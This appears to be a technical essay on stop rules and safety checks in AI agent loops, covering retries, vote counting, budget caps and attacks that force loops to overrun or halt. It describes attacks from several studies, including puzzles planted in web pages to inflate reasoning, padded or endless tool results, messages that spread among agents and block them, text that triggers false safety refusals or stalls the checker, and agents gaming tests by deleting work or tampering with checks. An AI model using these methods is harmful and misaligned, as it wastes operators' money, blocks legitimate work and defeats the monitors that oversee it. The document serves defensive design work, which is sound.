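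Other stop signals need the same treatment. A judge that scores agreement may give three identical placeholders a perfect score. A marginal-gain rule will register a sudden drop if it scores a placeholder as zero, or a plateau if it carries the old score forward.

Completion tests can also give the wrong result, because some pass when there is nothing to test. For example, a notice that an output was withheld passes a safety check because it contains no unsafe instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 tests with this kind of fault in their own published loops, and showed that an agent can pass such a test by deleting its work. The controller should therefore confirm that a committed output exists before testing it.

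### How missing votes change the winner

Two of five models vote A and three vote B, so B wins. The safety check then flags two of the B replies. If the controller counts only the remaining votes, A wins by two to one, although no model has changed its answer.

The check may even have flagged those replies because they were correct. If the question is which household cleaners produce a toxic gas when mixed, a correct reply contains more alarming detail than a vague wrong one.

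Requiring a minimum number of valid votes prevents missing votes from reversing the result. In a vote between two answers, removing one vote can turn a one-vote win into a tie but can't make the other side win. A panel of five should therefore need at least four valid votes. If only three are valid, the controller records the vote as undecided and defers or continues. A larger panel can tolerate more missing votes if the leader's margin is greater than the number missing.

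Asking the flagged models again doesn't remove the bias. If a model answers B 60% of the time, and the check flags 40% of its B replies and none of its A replies, B's share of the replies that pass is

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.40) = 47%.

The model's preferred answer has become the minority answer. When each answer is a single letter, the controller can avoid this by recording the letter as a vote and quarantining only the reasoning. This works if the problem is in the reasoning text. If the flag suggests that an attacker has taken over the model, the controller should discard the vote too.

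### Retrying until something passes

The obvious next step after a safety check flags a draft is to ask for another. Suppose that 90% of the drafts for some request are unsafe, and that the check catches 90% of the unsafe drafts but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Each attempt then has a 9% chance of producing an unsafe draft that passes, a 9.5% chance of producing a safe draft that passes, and an 81.5% chance of being flagged.

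If the attempts are independent, the chance of releasing an unsafe draft within *N* attempts is

(0.09 / 0.185) × (1 − 0.815ᴺ).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for the chance of releasing a correct answer.

| Attempts allowed | Releases an unsafe draft | Releases a safe draft | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
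| 3 | 22.3% | 23.6% | 54.1% |
| 10 | 42.4% | 44.7% | 12.9% |
| No limit | 48.6% | 51.4% | 0% |

On every attempt, about 49% of the drafts that pass the check are unsafe. Retrying raises the chance that a draft passes, on a request where releasing nothing was usually the best outcome.

On ordinary requests, retries do much more good than harm. If only 2% of drafts are unsafe, the same check releases an unsafe draft for about 0.2% of requests, with or without retries. It blocks 6.7% of first drafts, most of them safe, and one retry cuts the share of requests left without an answer to 0.45%.

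Each flag is evidence that a request is high-risk. If 1% of requests are high-risk, they make up 11% of the requests that the check flags once, 60% of those it flags twice and 95% of those it flags three times. Most of the ordinary requests that are flagged pass after one retry, while most of the requests that reach a second retry are high-risk, so retries need their own small cap. A limit of ten rounds may suit a loop that improves a draft, but the same limit on retries would lead to the release of an unsafe draft for 42% of the high-risk requests.

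The loop also needs a limit on flags across all rounds, since one retry per round still allows 20 retries in 20 rounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why such a limit has to cover the whole run. In their systems, a failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which restores the attempts allowed for the repeated steps. If each step also had its own limit on sending work back, two steps could send work to each other forever, so the systems use a single count for the whole run and never reset it.

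There is some direct evidence that an answer deserves less trust if it passes only after repeated attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts regrade mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the answers to questions that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. (This figure is unrelated to the 49% above.) Two language models also regraded the answers. One found about half as many errors as the experts, and the other about a quarter as many.

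### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that, for a given request, each draft and its verdict are independent of the earlier ones. Even when that holds, averages across requests can mislead. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B, which on average solves a problem in one mathematics set 27% of the time. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but they solve only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. A controller should likewise estimate the risk of retrying separately for difficult requests.

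Attempts within one request can depend on each other in ways that lower or raise the risk. If every draft repeats the same obvious fault and the check catches it each time, retries waste money but release little unsafe output. Something outside the draft may also trigger the check. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. The controller should therefore examine those sources before it retries.

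The risk is higher than the formula predicts if the writer receives the check's reason for flagging its draft. The next draft may be safer, or it may repeat the fault in wording the check misses, as happens in other loops where a writer learns to satisfy its judge.

### Revising until the evaluators approve

*Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety check as the stop rule. One model answers a medical question. Llama 3.1 then scores the answer for violations of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, from 0 to 9, and Phi-4 rates its risk from 1 to 5. The loop stops when both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, the controller combines the two evaluations into a short revision plan and the first model rewrites its answer. The loop allows at most five evaluations.

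The researchers ran 900 prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, once with DeepSeek R1 as the writer and once with Med-PaLM, a model trained for medicine:

| Result | DeepSeek R1 | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the first draft | 28% | 23% |
| Passed within five rounds | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| Average rounds, as stated | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| Fall in violation score | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Risky answers brought down to level 1 or 2 | 92.1% | 90.6% |

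The published counts are not fully consistent. The breakdown by round shows all 900 prompts eventually passing, which leaves none for the 52 failures with DeepSeek or the 74 with Med-PaLM. It also implies averages of 2.1 and 2.3 rounds, lower than the stated ones.

A more serious weakness is that the same models steered the revisions and scored the final answers, so the scores may overstate the improvement. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians need to validate the scores. The tests used only single questions, so the results don't cover conversations in which an earlier message changes what is safe to say.

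They also report no measure of usefulness. The lowest risk level is for answers with no actionable medical guidance, so a refusal could pass both tests. Refusing may be right for many of these prompts, but someone asking how to help a person who is choking needs instructions. The experiment can't show how often the loop would remove such instructions.

### Starting afresh until enough checkers approve

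*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method called Repeated Checking with Regeneration, which discards rejected drafts instead of revising them. For each draft, *n* copies of a checker model vote on whether to approve it. If fewer than *k* approve, the writer starts again from the original prompt, without seeing the rejected draft or the reasons for rejecting it. This prevents the writer from adapting to the checkers, but also from reusing any good work in the rejected draft.

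They tested it on two narrow tasks with six checkers, at least four of which had to approve:

- In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. With the checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. Each accepted answer cost 6.61 times as much as an unchecked one.
- In the second, an attack prompt tried to make a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 reveal a passcode. It succeeded in 11 of 50 trials. With the checkers, 3.2% of 1,000 accepted replies revealed something about the code. By the paper's own price ratio, each accepted reply cost about 10.8 times as much as an unchecked one.

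The second improvement is probably smaller than the fall from 22% to 3.2% suggests. The bot wrote 1,137 replies in the main test. The checkers correctly rejected 136 and missed 32 leaks, so only about 15% of the replies were leaks before checking.

Voting can help a great deal if the checkers make unrelated mistakes. In the example with 90% unsafe drafts, requiring four approvals from six independent checkers would cut the unsafe share of released drafts from 49% to about 1%. But if 3% of unsafe drafts got past all six checkers, the share would exceed 21%. Shared mistakes are common. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight model judges.

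More votes can make an accepted answer less likely to be correct when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found this with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA.

Watts and Sokol estimate that their method could reach one failure in a trillion at 109 times the unchecked cost on the first task and 160 times on the second. Their experiments did not get close to that rate. They fitted the estimates to samples of 50 to 100 drafts, which could easily miss a rare unsafe answer that nearly every checker approves. A stricter vote would make such an answer a larger share of the released drafts. Watts and Sokol's proof assumes that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe, which they acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee.

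The method also has no limit on attempts. If a model has no safe answer to a request, the loop either runs forever or eventually releases an unsafe one. A developer who uses the method should cap the number of attempts and return nothing when the loop reaches the cap.

### When the budget runs out

The medical loop has a cap, but its published algorithm handles the last round badly. If the fifth evaluation fails, the writer revises once more, and the controller returns that sixth draft without evaluating it. The draft carries a non-convergence label, but a program that reads only the text would treat the draft like any other answer.

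The controller should skip a revision if the remaining budget won't cover checking it, and return the best draft that has passed, or nothing if none has. *RegHarness* (2026) applies this rule to agents that write programs for robots. Its controller never commits a step that the verifier hasn't passed, even when the step has no tries left.

Anthropic's agent toolkit avoids the problem by leaving the final text out of the result when a run reaches its cap. A developer who wants to offer users a partial answer has to save committed drafts during the run.

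If a model writes a summary when the budget runs out, the summary is a new output that may repeat something unsafe, so the reserved budget has to cover checking it. If the check flags the summary, ordinary code can instead return a fixed message with the last committed draft.

Streaming can defeat these safeguards, because a user who sees text as the model writes it sees every draft before it is checked.

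### When one flag should end the loop

After most flags, the loop should quarantine the output and perhaps retry once. It should stop after a single flag if another round can't fix the cause, or if one more mistake by the check would do too much damage.

Tampering is the clearest case, because the controller can no longer rely on the next verdict if an agent tries to change the safety check, the logs or its own limits. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' procedure, any change to a protected file ends the loop before the check runs.

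The loop should also end if the controller can't find a clean state to return to, for example because the flagged text has spread through a shared memory with incomplete records. It should also end when an action is irreversible, because even a 9% chance that an unsafe output passes on the retry is too high. Some requests should not be retried, such as attempts to extract a Fable model's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic blocks outright.

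For less clear cases, the controller can keep a risk score and use it in later rounds. If clean rounds alone lower the score, an attacker can wait for it to drop and then try again. Suppose a suspicious event sets the score to 0.8, each clean round halves it, and the controller blocks sensitive actions while it is above 0.3. After two clean rounds the score is 0.2, and the controller no longer blocks those actions.

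LoopHarness prevents this by making some flags permanent. Its risk score after round *i* is

Ξᵢ = max(*r*ᵢ, γᵢΞᵢ₋₁),

where *r*ᵢ is the attack risk found in that round and γᵢ is the fraction of the old score that remains. Normally γᵢ is below 1, so old risk fades. Once a definite rule violation has occurred, such as a forged authorisation or altered memory, γᵢ stays at 1 for the rest of the session and the score can't fall. A high risk estimate alone doesn't trigger this, and neither does an uncertain judge or an action that is merely important. Otherwise, ordinary work could lock the system.

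Wu, Jia and colleagues tested LoopHarness on attacks that work through a loop's queue, memory or other lasting state. The attacks had a 0.1% success rate against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against the other defences. Without an attack, LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks. The researchers designed LoopHarness for these families of attack, so the results may not carry over to others.

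### Recording why the loop ended

The user needs to know whether a loop ended because the work passed a test or because the controller stopped it. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, a run ends as DONE, HALT, PAUSE, KILLED or ERROR, and only DONE is a claim about the work. HALT means the agent used up its attempts, while ERROR means the check couldn't evaluate the result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that agents managing computer networks similarly distinguish between missing evidence, an exhausted budget, a failed check and excessive risk.

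A combined controller could use these records:

| Reason for ending | Status | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Completion test passed | Complete | The draft that passed |
| Converged, or gain too small | Stopped, correctness not tested | Best committed draft and the name of the rule |
| Budget | Incomplete | Best committed draft, marked as partial, or nothing |
| Too few valid votes | Incomplete | A notice that a person will decide |
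| Safety halt | Incomplete | Nothing until a person has reviewed the earlier drafts |
| Check unavailable | Incomplete | Nothing until the check works again |

After a safety halt, earlier drafts need review even if they passed the check, because whatever caused the flagged draft to fail may have affected them too.

Provider labels can hide a safety stop. In Anthropic's batch processing, even a refused request is labelled `succeeded`. Inspect, a testing toolkit from UK AISI, gives refusals their own stop reason, `content_filter`. The checklist in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) includes naming each way a loop can end and never counting an error as success.

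Dropping these runs from the statistics is also misleading. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their checks on deliberately damaged work, the checks gave no verdict on 84 of 233 cases. The error rate excluded those cases and looked perfect.

The same thing can happen with safety halts. If 60 of 100 runs pass, 10 fail and 30 end in a safety halt, the success rate is 60%. Leaving out the halts raises it to 86%. A check that halted more of the failing runs would then raise the reported success rate, even though the agent completed no more tasks.

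## Attacks that force a loop to overrun or to halt

Even when a developer has put every check in the right order, an attacker can deliberately trigger a loop's stop rules or keep them from triggering. An overrun attack makes the loop use far more resources than its task needs, and a halting attack makes it stop or refuse legitimate work.

Overrun attacks exploit decisions that the loop leaves to the model, such as how long to think, whether to call another tool and when to declare the work finished. Halting attacks mostly exploit the safety check. A hard cap can turn an overrun into a halt. If a loop has a $5 cap and an attacker wastes that $5 before the task is complete, the loop stops with the task unfinished.

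### Inflated thinking

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant puzzles in web pages, documents and code that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answered the question as usual. The attacker only has to edit something the model reads, and the company running the application pays for the extra reasoning.

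OpenAI's o1 went from an average of 570 thinking tokens to 7,150 on factual questions with web pages as context, and from 160 to 7,440 on questions about short passages. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 95% on the factual questions and stayed at 100% on the passages. Accuracy fell on multi-step puzzles, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropping from 80% to 66% on a small set of murder mysteries.

Newer models were not more resistant. On the factual questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 thinking tokens, but the attack raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5.

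### Prolonged tool use

An attacker who controls a tool can add rounds to the loop as well as lengthen each reply. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered the text around tools so that agents made several long calls before receiving the correct result. With Llama 3.3 70B, average output on one benchmark rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens per query. Other work on the same chips ran at about half its normal speed.

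*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the agent's decision that it has finished. The attacker is a customer who adds a tool and an extra condition for finishing the task. The tool truthfully reports whether a background process has caught up with recent changes. If changes keep arriving, the process never catches up, and the agent keeps checking long after the real task is done. One agent went from 5 calls to 200, the most its budget allowed. An agent with a similar set-up stopped after 5 calls when there were no new changes, so a test on a quiet system would miss the problem.

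| Attack | Models or agents tested | What grew | Increase | Results under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OverThink*, short passages | Nine models, including o1, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking tokens | 13–46 times | 90–100% accurate |
| *OverThink*, coding | Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode | Thinking tokens | 1.1–12.7 times | All unit tests passed |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large | Output tokens | 66–658 times | 76–96% success, compared with 84–100% normally |
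| *OverServe* | Qwen3.8-27B, Nemotron 3 Super, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 | Tool calls or API requests | 1.4–94 times | All original task checks passed |

The success rates for *Beyond Max Tokens* count a correct answer only if the attack also worked, so they may understate how often the answers were right. The multipliers depend heavily on the starting point and the cap. The 658-fold increase, for example, began from 87 tokens. Yu, Mamo and colleagues report results for selected tasks, so their figures show what an attacker can achieve rather than a typical result.

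A completion test that checks only the final answer will miss these attacks, because the answer is usually fine. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, safety monitors that read the agent's output or the whole transcript flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since nothing in the text was unsafe. Five scanners flagged none of 22 *OverServe* tools.

An attacker can also pad a tool's results with extra text. Because the controller resends the history each round, 1,000 tokens of padding received in the first round of a 20-round loop go back to the model 19 times. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports one session whose total input was 14,293 times that of its first call. Any long session raises that ratio, so the prices are more informative. Attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, and harmless ones at most $0.025. Extra rounds seem to explain most of the difference, since among sessions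 of four rounds each, the most expensive attack added only 25% to 31% to the cost.

### Blocking messages that spread among agents

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied messages that make an agent repeat them and pass them to its neighbours. Each affected agent stops contributing to the task, and the group uses up its budget on repetition. Accidental errors also spread between agents, but these messages only spread and block the agents' work.

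The layout of the network made a large difference. The ranges cover four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Layout | Share of agents blocked | Average turns to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Star (all messages pass through a central agent) | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Random links | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 |

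In a star network, a message needs at most two steps to reach any agent. The centre is also a good place for a check, because blocking a message there protects all the other agents.

When every agent could read every message, CORBA blocked 63% to 100% of the agents in groups of three and 30% to 92% in groups of ten. In open conversations among six agents, it blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns. In one set-up of five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, a crude instruction to repeat an action and pass the instruction on blocked 74% of agents, compared with 22% for CORBA. All the models tested are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

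Blocked agents can also trigger a convergence rule, because their messages stop changing. The loop then ends early with a useless answer that the controller records as agreement. Jing and colleagues suggest that divided memory, separate privileges and network monitoring may defend better than general text filters.

### Induced false alarms

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) added short text to harmless requests to make a safety check reject them. Most safety research instead looks at how attackers get unsafe text past a check. The added text made Llama Guard 3, an open safety model, reject over 97% of requests, but GPT-4o rejected less than 16%. The strongest version of the attack required access to the safety model's weights and a way to add text to the user's requests, such as a tampered template.

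In a loop, similar text could arrive in a tool result or a message from another agent. If it stays in the history, every later check of the history will include it, but it may be less effective there. Against Llama Guard 3, the success rate fell from 98.8% when the text came at the end of a request to 83.5% when it came at a random position, and long requests were harder to block than short ones.

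Some checks raise so many false alarms that they can halt a loop without an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that two detectors flagged about 30% of harmless tool results on one benchmark. If a loop halted at every alarm, these two would stop 60% and 69% of tasks, while several other detectors would stop 0% to 3%. One of the two flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a developer should test a detector on the kind of tool results it will check in use.

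Suspicious words alone can trigger a false alarm. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one attack-like word and 10.62% of those with three, though two other models flagged none. Stricter checks can raise more false alarms. In *Reflect-Guard* (2026), the stricter model missed 103 unsafe prompts instead of 291, but its false alarms rose from 34 to 142.

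### Stalling the check

An attacker can also halt a loop by making its safety check run for too long. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made the checking model write a far longer analysis than it needed. Token use rose 13 to 63 times across eight models, and the delay in working agent systems reached 148 times the normal length. When several agents share one check, they wait in the same queue, so a single document with planted text can delay them all. More capable checking models sometimes took even longer because they followed the planted text more closely.

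A time or token limit on the check ends the delay but leaves the controller without a verdict. If the controller then blocks the action (fails closed), anyone who can stall the check can stop the work. If it allows the action (fails open), an attacker can stall the check to get an unsafe action through.

Failing open doesn't help against induced false alarms, because the check has returned a verdict. When a check stalls, the controller can fail closed only for actions with outside effects, so an attacker could delay a payment but not get one approved.

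### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Effect on overruns | Effect on forced halts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each source | Limits what one source can waste | Leaves money for the rest of the task | Design reasoning |
| Cost alarm | Stops unusual growth early | Can cause halts if set too low | Replayed attacks and some live tests |
| Isolating a refused item | None | Lets the rest of the batch continue | Design reasoning |
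| Second path for blocked work | None | Recovers work that a check wrongly blocked | Indirect |

A cap on the whole session limits the bill, but in *Beyond Max Tokens* the attack tended to use up whatever the cap allowed. Each source, such as a website, tool or customer, can also have its own budget. In a session with a $5 cap and a limit of $0.50 per source, one malicious page would leave $4.50 for everything else. The session still needs its overall cap, because an attacker with pages on twenty websites could otherwise spend $10.

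Identifying which source caused extra computation is hard because the model's thinking isn't labelled by source. The controller can attribute each round's computation to the sources the model first read in that round, but this is only a rough guide. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the thinking effort from the user's question alone, so that outside text can't raise it.

When an agent is waiting on a condition, the controller can limit the number of status checks and then report that the condition is still pending. Keeping the target fixed also helps. Yu, Mamo and colleagues found that an agent with a moving target reached the 40-turn cap, but it stopped normally after a median of 22 calls when the tool waited only for changes that existed at the first check.

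Alarms on context growth have the most direct evidence. At the middle setting used by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, the alarm fires if the context grows in one round by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first call. It fired in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. Together with limits on tokens, tool calls and spending, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. An attacker who knows the thresholds can keep growth just below them, so the other limits are still necessary.

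Those limits can also halt legitimate work. In one test, a fixed limit on consecutive rounds of tool calls interrupted all 60 long workflows. In another test, a $0.10 spending cap cut off 9 of 24 workflows after each had completed nine of its ten milestones. A schedule that released up to $0.16 as the agent passed verified milestones cut off none, though the larger budget may explain the difference.

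An alarm on context growth can also miss attacks that add little to the history. The next round's context may omit hidden thinking, and a status report may be only a few words long. The controller should therefore track thinking tokens and repeated calls too, and compare them with normal runs of the same task.

Shortening the history reduces the number of tokens that padding adds to later steps. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues replaced old tool results with short lists of facts, agents using one provider completed 10 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, and agents using another completed 11. When the researchers deleted the old results instead, agents completed only 2 of the 12 with each provider.

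Isolation matters most when a controller checks many items together. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and one flag blocks the whole batch, a batch of 50 harmless items has about a 40% chance of being blocked. An attacker can block the batch by planting just one item that gets flagged. If the controller checks each item separately, the other 49 can continue.

Checking items separately costs more, but the controller can save money by splitting only the batches that the check flags. It checks each half of a flagged batch, then splits the flagged half again until it isolates the bad item. Finding one bad item among 64 this way takes 13 checks instead of 64. This works only when the item triggers the check by itself. If the danger comes from a combination of items, the smaller groups may all pass, and the controller should hold the whole batch for review. Separate queues for different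 customers would also keep one stalled check from delaying everyone.

A second path sends blocked work to a different check or to a person. The second check should use a different kind of model. In Zhang, Xiong and Mao's experiments, text designed to trigger Llama Guard 3 also triggered the related Llama Guard 2 on 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o on only 0.7%. The second check must catch unsafe work at least as reliably as the first, or an attacker could trigger the first check to reach the weaker one.

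A person can make the final decision, but an attack that blocks most requests would also overwhelm the reviewers. The controller should limit how many reviews each source can trigger, so that one attacker can't fill the queue and delay everyone else's requests.
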